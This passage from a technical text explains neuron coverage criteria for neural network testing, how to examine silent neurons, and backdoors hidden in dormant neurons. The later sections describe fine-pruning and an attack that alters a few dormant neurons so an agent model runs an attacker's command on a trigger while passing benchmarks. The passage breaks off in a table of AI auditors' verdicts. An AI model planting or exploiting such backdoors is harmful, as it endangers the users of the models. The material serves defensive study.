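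It can also be complete without any test near the corner. Any number $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, so an engineer can replace $h_3$ with a neuron that works the other way round:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.9 - x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 41\,h_1 + 39\,h_2 + 40\,u - 76$$

When the inputs add up to at most 1.9, $40u$ equals $76 - 40x_1 - 40x_2$, and the output is again $x_1 - x_2$. Above 1.9, $u$ is 0 and the output is $41x_1 + 39x_2 - 76$, which is 4 at (1, 1). The two networks give the same output for every input. But here $u$ is on for ordinary inputs and off in the corner near (1, 1), so a single test at (0.2, 0.7) activates all three neurons. That test gives 100% neuron coverage and leaves no neurons silent, but it doesn't exercise the hidden behaviour.

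Neuron coverage therefore depends on both what a function does and how training happened to encode it. Statement coverage has the same weakness. A program could compute the corner formula and then add a correction if the sum is below 1.9. Ordinary tests would run every line, and only branch coverage would show that they never skipped the correction.

The equivalent for a ReLU network requires the tests to switch each neuron both on and off, which gives $2n$ states to cover for $n$ neurons. If the ordinary tests include inputs of exactly 0, which switch off $h_1$ and $h_2$, they cover five of the six states in either version of the example. The missing state is "$h_3$ on" in one and "$u$ off" in the other. This criterion reveals the untested state however the network encodes the function, although the input (0.951, 0.95) would still be enough to cover it.

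### Combinations of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Let $s_n(p)$ be the state of neuron $n$, on or off, in test $p$. Under their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, two tests $p$ and $q$ cover neuron $i$ and a neuron $j$ in the next layer if

$$s_i(p) \neq s_i(q), \quad s_j(p) \neq s_j(q), \quad s_m(p) = s_m(q) \text{ for every other neuron } m \text{ in the layer of } i$$

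Coverage is the share of such neuron pairs for which the test set contains two suitable tests. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes state between two tests must be on in one of them.

In the rewritten example, we can treat a positive output $y$ as on and a negative one as off. The tests (0.94, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.96) then cover the pair of $u$ and $y$. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay on and $x_1 - x_2$ stays at −0.01, but $u$ goes from 0.01 to 0 and $y$ rises from −0.01 to 0.39. Tests with inputs of at most 0.9 can't cover this pair, because $u$ stays on in all of them.

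The criterion is weaker than MC/DC in one respect. The other neurons must keep the same state, but their values may change by any amount, so they may cause the decision to flip. This happens in Sun and colleagues' first worked example. One neuron switches off, and a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14 before its ReLU. But the drop below zero is entirely due to a different neuron, which rises from 0 to 2. That rise doesn't count as a change of state because the definition treats a sum of exactly zero as on.

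In three variants, a large change in value counts in place of a switch between on and off, for the first neuron, the second or both. The tester has to define "large". In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to grow by a factor of 2 in one variant and 5 in another, and they call these choices experimental.

Comparing tests in pairs also takes a lot of computation, since 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs. The experiments on handwritten digits used ten networks with a few hundred neurons each, and the generated tests reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) left the criterion out of their comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, partly because they found it infeasible for networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

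The most complete approach would cover every joint pattern of on and off states. Each neuron doubles the number of patterns, so $n$ neurons have $2^n$. The example network has 8 patterns, a network with 10 neurons has 1,024, and one with 100 neurons has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion tests a second, testing each pattern of the 100-neuron network once would take about 40 trillion years.

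Many of the patterns are impossible, which leaves fewer to cover but makes coverage harder to measure. In the example, $h_3$ can fire only when $h_1$ and $h_2$ both do, so only five of the eight patterns can occur. A tester who reports covering 4 of 8 patterns has covered 4 of the 5 possible ones. To know that, the tester must prove that three of the eight patterns are unreachable, which requires the formal methods in a later section.

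A compromise is to cover every joint state of small groups of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million such states for groups of two and 1.3 billion for groups of three. Covering groups of two would be enough to expose the gap in both versions of the example, because it includes covering every state of each neuron.

### How strongly neurons fire

Ma and colleagues kept to single neurons but measured them more finely. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron $n$, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. For $k$-multisection coverage, they divide this range into $k$ equal sections and count how many the tests reach:

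$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that some test reaches})}{k\,|N|}$$

Two further criteria count outputs outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that exceed $\mathrm{high}_n$ on at least one test, and $L$ the set of neurons that fall below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Boundary coverage uses both sets, and strong activation coverage only the upper one:

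$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

The main choice here is which data to use for setting the ranges. If the training inputs for the example network also stop at 0.9, $h_3$ is always 0 and there is no range to divide. If they fill the whole square, the range of $h_3$ is 0 to 0.1, and with $k = 10$, covering the top section requires an input whose coordinates add up to at least 1.99. Any such input gives an output of about 3.6 or more, so a tester who met this criterion would find the hidden behaviour. A third party without the training data can't set the ranges this way.

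In the rewritten network, $u$ ranges from 0 to 1.9. Even with $k = 1{,}000$, the lowest section extends to 0.0019, so a test at (0.95, 0.949) covers it without turning $u$ off. Boundary coverage has a similar weakness. If the ranges come from inputs of at most 0.9, the lowest recorded value of $u$ is 0.1, and (0.94, 0.94) counts as a new extreme because $u$ falls to 0.02. The output there is still correctly 0.

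Some of these percentages can never reach 100. A ReLU neuron that was off for any training input has a lower limit of 0 and can't go below it, so boundary coverage can't exceed 50% in a network of such neurons. The number of tests also limits coverage. Ma and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 10,000 sections and ran 10,000 test images. Even if a neuron's outputs were spread uniformly at random over its range, that many tests would be expected to reach only 63% of the sections, which makes the 39.7% they measured on one small digit network less alarming.

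Top-$k$ coverage compares the neurons within a layer. It is the share of neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T, k) = \frac{|\{n \in N : n \text{ is among the top } k \text{ of its layer for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In the original example network, $h_3$ is never among the top one or two neurons, even at (1, 1), where it is 0.1 and the other two are 1. Top-$k$ coverage doesn't include the outgoing weights, so the factor of 40 doesn't affect it. Ma and colleagues also count the distinct patterns of top neurons across all layers. On the image network VGG-19, they found 4,999 patterns in 5,000 images, so the count gives hardly any more information than the number of images.

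### Distance from the training data and spread within a layer

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, starts from the idea that a good test should differ from the training data, but not too much. The surprise of an input measures how far the network's activations on it are from its activations on the training data. As *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) explains, one version estimates how likely it is that the network saw a similar input in training, and the other uses a distance between activations. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum $S$, divides the range from 0 to $S$ into $m$ equal buckets, and calculates

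$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of buckets that contain the surprise of some } x \in T}{m}$$

Suppose the training inputs for the example network densely fill the square up to 0.9, and surprise is the distance to the nearest training activations. The input (1, 0), where the network works correctly, has a surprise of 0.1, and (1, 1), where it fails, has a surprise of about 0.17. Both inputs register as unusual, but these values don't show which output is wrong. If an attacker had put (1, 1) in the training data to plant a backdoor, that input would have a surprise of zero.

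The settings are the layer, the distance, the maximum and the number of buckets. Yuan and colleagues found the results very sensitive to such choices. One version compares every test with all the training activations, so it took more than 12 hours to assess a single test set for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

They proposed a criterion called NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, which has no threshold or bucket size. It is based on covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ is the average of $(a_i - \bar a_i)(a_j - \bar a_j)$ over the tests, where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $\bar a_i$ its mean. For $i = j$ this is the variance of a single neuron. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons,

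$$\mathrm{NLC}(T) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}_l(i, j)|$$

NLC grows when neurons' outputs spread out or vary together more strongly. An input close to the average can lower it, so Yuan and colleagues update the value only when it would rise. NLC has no maximum, and it doesn't identify any neuron or state that the tests missed. Yuan and colleagues concede that coverage values are hard to interpret.

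A rare behaviour also has little influence on NLC. In the original example, $h_3$ accounts for only about 0.2% of the NLC if the tests cover the whole input square evenly. The table compares the criteria on both versions of the network, using a fine grid of test inputs from 0 to 0.9. For $k$-multisection coverage, the ranges come from the whole input square.

| Criterion | Network with $h_3$ | Network with $u$ |
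|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, $t = 0$ | 67% | 100% |
| Each neuron both on and off | 5 of 6 states | 5 of 6 states |
| Joint on/off patterns | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| $k$-multisection, $k = 10$ | 63% | 93% |
| Top-1 coverage | 67% | 100% |
| NLC | 0.015 | 0.060 |

The function and the tests are the same in both columns, but the NLC values differ by a factor of four, so it makes little sense to compare the NLC of two networks or to set one pass mark for all networks. In the network with $u$, adding tests at (0.95, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.95) would raise $k$-multisection coverage to 100%, although both are far from the hidden behaviour.

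### What changes in language models

Most of these criteria were designed for networks that process one image at a time. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes a separate activation for each neuron at each token of a text, so the tester has to choose how to combine these values.

One option is to take a neuron's highest value across the tokens, so that it counts as active if it fires on any of them. Long texts then raise coverage quickly. Another is to average over the tokens, as *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) does for several transformer models. This keeps the calculation manageable but can hide the rare activations that matter here. If a neuron outputs 10 on a single trigger word and 0 on the other 127 tokens of a text, its average is 0.08, well below 0.25, the lowest threshold in the paper's experiments.

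The definition of a neuron also changes. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of attention heads, the outputs of feed-forward blocks, and the activations inside those blocks. Many of these values never pass through an activation function and can be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning as a threshold. Even inside the blocks, smooth activation functions rarely output exactly zero. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as "on" or "off", and criteria such as sign-sign coverage lose much of their meaning.

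Neuron coverage can depend heavily on the threshold. On 5,000 correctly classified texts, coverage of the language model BERT was 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. At the same thresholds, coverage of Llama-2 was 97% and 37%. Coverage of image networks varies just as widely. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) first rescaled the outputs within each layer to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over eight networks, the unaltered test images covered 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.75.

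Some criteria are impractical for large networks. The covariance matrix for a layer of 10,000 neurons has 100 million entries, which is feasible, but Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign and top-$k$ coverage because they required too much computation. They also tested causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion that measures the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a dependence. To limit the computation, they applied it to only three layers.

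High coverage is also less informative when a neuron has several functions, like the "John" neuron described earlier, because testing any one of them is enough to mark the neuron as covered.

### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

Researchers usually test these criteria with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. If coverage reflects a test set's ability to find faults, adding adversarial examples should raise it. Ma and colleagues found that it did, with strong activation coverage rising from 13.5% to 27.7% on one digit-recognition network. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. But they had added 10,000 adversarial images to 10,000 ordinary ones, and did not compare the result with adding 10,000 images that the network got right.

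Ren and colleagues made that comparison for language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which the model got wrong, or 5,000 "noisy" versions, with similar small changes that left the answer the same. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect on the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. Among models of the type that includes Llama-2, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the noisy texts and by 22.6 with the adversarial ones. Across all criteria and types of model, the adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones (one passage of the paper has 0.28%), so coverage rose almost entirely because the texts were new. The difference between the two was statistically significant in 16 of 33 configurations, so it is probably real, but it is far too small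 to help a tester.

Yuan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the older criteria using image networks. They took 1,000 test images, applied adversarial changes too weak to change the network's answer, and compared them with all 10,000 unaltered test images. With one attack method, the 1,000 altered images raised boundary and strong activation coverage more than the 10,000 unaltered ones did. Of the four criteria checked, only NLC ranked the sets as expected on every network with both attack methods.

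NLC's designers answered the critics of neuron coverage by arguing that the older criteria fail because they treat neurons separately, and that a criterion based on whole layers can succeed. The results for language models don't support this argument. In every classification experiment by Ren and colleagues, adding adversarial texts lowered the value of the plain version of NLC. The version that updates only when the value would rise gave mixed results and depended on the order of the tests.

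Another claim is that coverage can guide the search for faults, even if it is a poor score for a finished test set. Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that activate previously inactive neurons and also make several networks trained for the same task disagree. They found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered into a guard rail when the image became slightly darker. But they note that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. Their method detects wrong answers by the disagreement between networks.

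Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the claim by modifying two standard attack methods to reward more even activation within a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and calculated 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The images tended to look less natural as coverage rose. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and how evenly the predictions were spread across classes, 21 were negative.

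This result is partly built into the experiment. The added term competes with the attack for control of the same image, so it isn't surprising that average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The study is good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal in itself, which is how the paper presents it, but weaker evidence about test sets assembled for other reasons. The paper reports a lack of correlation and explicitly rejects the view that neuron coverage is useless.

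Ren and colleagues used coverage to choose which altered texts to alter again. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts out of 10,000. Guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that chance could easily explain. Boundary coverage produced 1,815, strong activation coverage 1,801, and all three criteria combined 2,045. The best gain was 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match its results. On an image network, Yuan and colleagues found 8,716 errors in 10,000 images with guidance by NLC and 4,730 with random changes. Guidance by neuron coverage kept only 1,817 images, of which 1,063 were errors.

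### Whether coverage measures variety

Coverage may be more useful for checking how varied a test set is. Yuan and colleagues compared a real test set with two sets of noisy copies of just 100 images, one the same size as the real set and the other ten times as large. A measure of variety should rank the real set first, and NLC ranked the sets correctly. Most of the older criteria gave the highest value to the largest set of copies, because they mainly measured quantity. On one image network, the real set added 2.2 points of neuron coverage beyond what the training data had reached, while the largest set of copies added 4.5.

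Ren and colleagues tried the same idea on texts, and the older criteria did better. The coverage values matched the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage matched it every time, while NLC often did not. One of the 26 successes seems to be an error, because the printed value for the real texts is slightly lower than the one for the larger set of altered copies. The two studies may disagree partly because Yuan and colleagues counted only coverage beyond the training data, and because random noise in an image can push neurons out of their usual range more easily than small edits to a text.

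In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared the coverage from 2,500 texts in one category, 5,000 texts in the same category, and 5,000 texts split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59% for the smallest set, 67.5% for the larger single-category set, and 83% for the two-category set. Two of the three exceptions arose because a low threshold had already brought coverage close to 100%.

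These experiments compare test sets that differ broadly. All the faults in them are adversarial examples, and none of the studies planted a backdoor to see whether coverage would help a tester find it. A set of prompts can vary in topic and language, reach high coverage, and still lack the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

### Using a coverage figure

The list of uncovered neurons is more useful than the coverage percentage for finding dormant parts, because it shows where the tests provided no evidence. The next section describes how to examine those neurons. If the network uses ReLU, the list should also include neurons that never switched off during the tests, since the hidden behaviour may begin when one of them switches off.

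Coverage can also help compare two test sets for the same checkpoint. Suppose a developer has 10,000 English prompts and can add 1,000 more. If 1,000 Welsh prompts activate many neurons that the original prompts did not, and 1,000 further English ones activate almost none, the Welsh prompts are probably the better addition. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are the same size and coverage is measured with the same settings. Similarly, when people can label only a small part of a collection of texts, Ren and colleagues suggest choosing the part with the highest coverage, because it is likely to have a better balance of categories.

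A coverage percentage can't be converted into a failure rate, and the rule of three doesn't apply to inputs selected or generated to raise coverage. A tester who wants both high coverage and a statistical bound on the failure rate should keep a random sample for the bound and use the other inputs only to look for faults.

A figure such as "95% neuron coverage" means little without the threshold, the definition of a neuron, the method of combining values across tokens and the number of tests. For criteria based on ranges or surprise, the reader also needs to know which data the baseline came from. It matters too whether the developer generated inputs specifically to raise the figure, because one input like (0.951, 0.95) is enough to mark a neuron as covered, and a search that stops as soon as the neuron fires will tend to find such inputs.

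## Examining the neurons that stayed silent

After measuring coverage, a tester has a list of neurons that never fired. Some can't fire on any input, some respond to a word that the tests didn't include, and a few might belong to a backdoor. To tell them apart, the tester first checks how much data the list is based on, then clamps the neurons to confirm that they have no effect on ordinary inputs. The tester can then remove them, force them on to see what they do, or read their weights.

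In the example network with inputs of at most 0.9, the list contains only $h_3$. Clamping it at 0 changes nothing on these inputs, because it is already 0. Removing it leaves all the test results unchanged and changes the output at (1, 1) from 4 to 0. Forcing it to 0.1 on any of the test inputs raises the output by 4. Its weights show that it fires when the inputs add up to more than 1.9. In a large network, all of these steps are harder and any of them can mislead.

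### How many neurons stay silent

Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of OPT-66B, the largest OPT model, stayed silent on 20 million tokens of text. The text came from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, legal documents, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament. All the silent neurons were in the first half of the network. They suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough for a large model to have a separate neuron for each, while later layers deal with meanings, which are far too numerous for that.

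Some of the silent neurons may still be able to fire, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often. With 95% confidence, a neuron that was silent on 20 million tokens fires on at most $3/20{,}000{,}000 = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ of tokens in similar text. At that rate, it could still fire 150 times per billion tokens, or 15,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 billion tokens a day.

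The real limit is somewhat higher, because neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent. The 95% confidence level also applies to each neuron separately, so if 10,000 neurons each fired at exactly this rate, about 500 would still be silent on all 20 million tokens.

A neuron can also stay silent because of a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions, regardless of content, and others that fire only within certain ranges of positions. A test set of short prompts would never activate a neuron that responds only to, say, positions 1,000 to 1,500.

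*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained ReLU models with a penalty on activations, because a model runs faster if most of its neurons are off. In a model with 5,632 neurons per layer, an average of 911 were active at each token without the penalty, and fewer than 30 with the paper's recommended penalty. With that penalty, more than 30% of the neurons stayed silent for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Silence over a million tokens only limits a neuron's firing rate to 3 in a million, which is 20 times weaker than the limit from 20 million tokens, so it makes little sense to compare this 30% with the 70% in OPT.

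Cetin and colleagues also found that the first tokens of a text and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most neurons, while pieces of web addresses activated the fewest. Many short, varied texts will therefore probably shorten a tester's list of silent neurons more than the same amount of repetitive web text, although the tester also needs some long texts to activate the neurons that respond to late positions.

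Most neurons that are silent on one input become active on others. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave the language model BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages and noted which neurons were inactive at the last token in all ten. On questions about facts, fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed inactive for every question in the test set. When the researchers checked every token of a question instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout. For this reason, they advise caution in removing neurons. They counted every negative activation as inactive, but BLOOMZ's activation function lets small negative values through, so some of their "inactive" neurons may have had an effect.

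A tester can check how settled a list is by measuring a recovery rate. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts the units that are silent over one long stretch of text and then looks at the next:

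$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{units silent in the first stretch that fire in the second}}{\text{units silent in the first stretch}}$$

Each stretch contains 10 to 50 million tokens. The paper describes counts from a single batch of text as noisy, because they often mark rare features as dead. In its experiments the network is still training, so a unit may recover because its weights have changed. A finished checkpoint has fixed weights, so a neuron can recover only because the text is different. If a tester splits the test data in half and a fifth of the neurons that were silent in the first half fire in the second, the list is far from complete and the tester needs more data.

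### Rarely used experts

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that the router doesn't choose contributes exactly nothing, whatever its activation function, so silent experts are easier to count than silent neurons. According to *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), researchers have often found that a few experts receive a large share of the tokens. Developers who want a smaller model look for rarely chosen experts and delete them.

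*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) shows how to collect the data. For each token, the researchers recorded which experts the router chose, how much weight it gave them, and what they produced. They used two sets of text: 111,000 coding prompts and the records of an agent working on 500 software tasks. Both sets consist of programming, which is fine for a model that will only write code, but an expert that mainly handles French legal texts could look useless in both.

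The subject of the text affects which experts are selected more than the amount of text does. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selects the eight most important experts in each layer. At least 91.7% of the selection stayed the same when the researchers used a quarter of the text or twice as much, but 22–30% changed when they switched to another subject. On average, 4.33 experts per layer were selected for every subject and 2.83 for only one. The final model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points when about a quarter of the selection changed. This small difference is reassuring for a developer who wants a cheaper model, but much less so for someone looking for rare behaviour, which would hardly affect average accuracy.

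Experts can also go unused during training. *GatePro* (2025) counts the experts that receive no tokens in a training step. After 4,000 steps, the shallow layers had almost no unused experts, while the deeper layers took longer to reach that point. In OPT, the silent neurons were in the early layers, so a tester can't assume that inactive components are concentrated in the same part of every network, and should count them layer by layer.

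### Clamping neurons and measuring the effect

Clamping a neuron at zero is informative only if its output isn't already zero. It is most useful in models with smooth activation functions, where a "silent" neuron usually has a small output that may or may not matter. The cheapest measure is the neuron's direct contribution to the output of its layer. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) calculates the length of the difference between the layer's output with the neuron and without it. For a single token this is

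$$\|a_k w_k\| = |a_k|\,\|w_k\|$$

where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation and $w_k$ is the list of its outgoing weights. A tester can compute this for all the neurons of a layer at once. In the example network at (1, 1), it is 4 for $h_3$ and 1 for each of the others, although $h_3$ has by far the smallest activation.

The direct contribution leaves out the later layers, which can amplify a small change or cancel a large one. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a study from Microsoft, instead define dormancy by what happens to the model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the original model and $Q(t)$ its probability when some neurons are clamped, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

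$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and clamping changes this to 52% and 48%, the KL divergence is 0.0008. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant on a set of prompts if the average over all the positions they measure is at most a chosen tolerance $\kappa$:

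$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) \le \kappa$$

In two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the researchers clamped 128 neurons of one layer at once. The average KL divergence over 20,000 positions stayed below $10^{-3}$. By a standard inequality, clamping therefore moved at most 2.2% of the probability between tokens on average. The layer in Nemotron-Terminal-8B has more than 12,000 neurons, so 128 is about 1% of them. However, the researchers chose from only 256 candidates, and there may be many more dormant neurons.

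An average KL divergence can hide a large effect at a few positions. If the original model is almost certain of a token and clamping reduces its probability to 0.005%, the KL divergence at that position is about 10. One such position in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average. A set of neurons can therefore count as dormant at $\kappa = 10^{-3}$ and still determine the model's output at one token in 10,000. A test report should give the largest value as well as the average. Zeng and colleagues also track how often the most likely token stays the same. They warn that a neuron may look dormant on short prompts but become active on longer ones, or when the model is working as an agent.

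It matters that they clamp the whole set together, because a thousand neurons that each have a negligible effect may have a large one in combination. The number of clamped neurons is also a poor guide to the damage. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons made a model with 72 billion parameters useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The researchers found a similar weakness in all 21 models they tested, and the collapse was sudden rather than gradual. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues could zero most of the activations they studied with little loss, because they chose the weakest.

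### Forcing neurons on and reading their weights

To learn what a silent neuron would do if it fired, the tester has to stimulate it, which means holding it at a positive value during an ordinary input and watching the output. Clamping the neuron at zero can't show this. In the example network, the output rises by 2 when $h_3$ is held at 0.05 and by 4 when it is held at 0.1, so the tester learns that the neuron has a strong effect on the output without finding an input that activates it.

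Choosing a realistic value is difficult. Setting $h_3$ to 1 raises the output by 40, but no input in the square can bring $h_3$ above 0.1. Holding $u$ at 0 in the rewritten network has the same problem, since at (0.2, 0.7) it gives −40.5, which no real input produces. Almost any neuron in a deep network will have a large effect if the tester forces it far enough, so a strong reaction is only a reason to look closer.

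Some backdoor scanners stimulate neurons to work out what the trigger looks like. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Liu and others (not the team behind fine-pruning), but note that such methods make assumptions that don't fit an agent. They typically look for an input that pushes an image classifier towards one particular class, whereas an agent produces a command token by token, and the trigger may be part of a long context.

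A tester who reads the weights does not have to choose a value. The outgoing weights of a neuron in a language model form a list of numbers that the model adds to its running representation of the text. By comparing this list with the one that stands for each token, the tester can see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Voita and colleagues did this for the neuron that detects "weather" and found that it promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens also suppress those same tokens, so a tester who looks only at what a neuron promotes will often miss this effect.

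Voita and colleagues applied this method to neurons that fire, but silent neurons have outgoing weights too. A silent neuron whose weights strongly promote a token that starts a system command deserves more attention than one whose weights promote "conditions". The method is rougher for neurons in early layers, because many later layers can change the result before it reaches the output.

When the neuron would fire depends on its incoming weights, not its outgoing ones. Incoming weights are easiest to interpret near the start of the network, where the neuron's inputs still resemble individual words. In later layers, those inputs are the results of long calculations, so the tester usually has to search for an input to the network that activates the neuron.

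### Removing silent neurons

A tester who can't establish what the silent neurons do may decide that deleting them is safest. Liu and colleagues tested this as a defence against backdoors. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of every neuron in a late layer, and removes the neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender measures accuracy on clean inputs after each removal and stops when it has fallen too far.

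They observed roughly three phases. The first neurons the defender removes are active on neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger, so removing them doesn't affect accuracy or the backdoor. The next ones are active only when the trigger is present, so the backdoor stops working as they are removed, while accuracy on clean inputs stays about the same. Finally, the defender reaches neurons that the network needs for clean inputs, and accuracy falls.

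Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks: a face recogniser triggered by the sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign recogniser triggered by a sticky note on the sign. When they stopped after a 4% drop in accuracy, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

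The backdoors stopped working only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can only measure accuracy on clean inputs. From that they can tell when they have removed too many neurons, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

A backdoor can also share neurons with normal behaviour, in which case removing the silent neurons doesn't affect the backdoor. So Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on clean data after pruning, and called the combination fine-pruning. Fine-tuning changes only neurons that are active on the training inputs, so it tends to leave a backdoor in silent neurons alone but can overwrite one in shared neurons. Pruning and fine-tuning should therefore complement each other. The table gives the attack's success rate after each defence.

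| Network | Backdoor in silent neurons: fine-tuning only | Backdoor in silent neurons: fine-pruning | Backdoor in shared neurons: fine-tuning only | Backdoor in shared neurons: fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 44% | 2% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 92% | 29% | 42% | 37% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in every case, and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The theory doesn't fully explain these results, because fine-tuning alone also removed the face network's backdoor, which was in silent neurons. The attack success rates for traffic signs remained at 29% and 37% partly because any wrong answer counted as a success there, whereas the attacker needed a particular answer in the other two networks.

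Liu and colleagues did not claim that fine-pruning was guaranteed to stop future attacks, and later attackers have found ways around it. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) report that their attack on image classifiers easily gets past existing defences, including fine-pruning.

The 2018 experiments also used image and speech networks with ReLU neurons, and the results may not carry over to language models. Deleting two thirds of a layer could remove abilities that the clean data doesn't test, such as skill in a rarely used language. Removing only the most dormant neurons is safer for the model but may miss a backdoor, depending on where it is. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons in their own attack are candidates for pruning because they matter so little on ordinary inputs, but say this doesn't establish whether a given pruning rule would stop the attack.

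### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

In their Lazarus attack, Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor by altering only six or seven dormant neurons in each of three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The models were working as agents that could run commands on a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, it did so in at least 98.8% of the recorded test runs that contained the trigger. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

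Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) and each altered version completed 37 (42.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the altered versions scored 0 to 4 percentage points lower. Someone who downloads only an altered version sees a respectable score and doesn't have the original's score to compare it with.

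The researchers also tested Nemotron-Terminal-8B's predictions on 2,169 recorded runs without the trigger. The command never appeared, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.14% by the rule of three. When they let the model write freely, the command appeared in 0.14% of the runs without the trigger, or about 3 of 2,169. A tester who runs the model several thousand times and inspects every command might therefore notice something odd without knowing the trigger. However, the command appeared without the trigger for only one of the two types of trigger they tested.

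Zeng and colleagues then asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect 114 altered checkpoints and 103 clean ones from public sources. The models received one checkpoint at a time and had two hours to decide whether someone had tampered with it. They could read its weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
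|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
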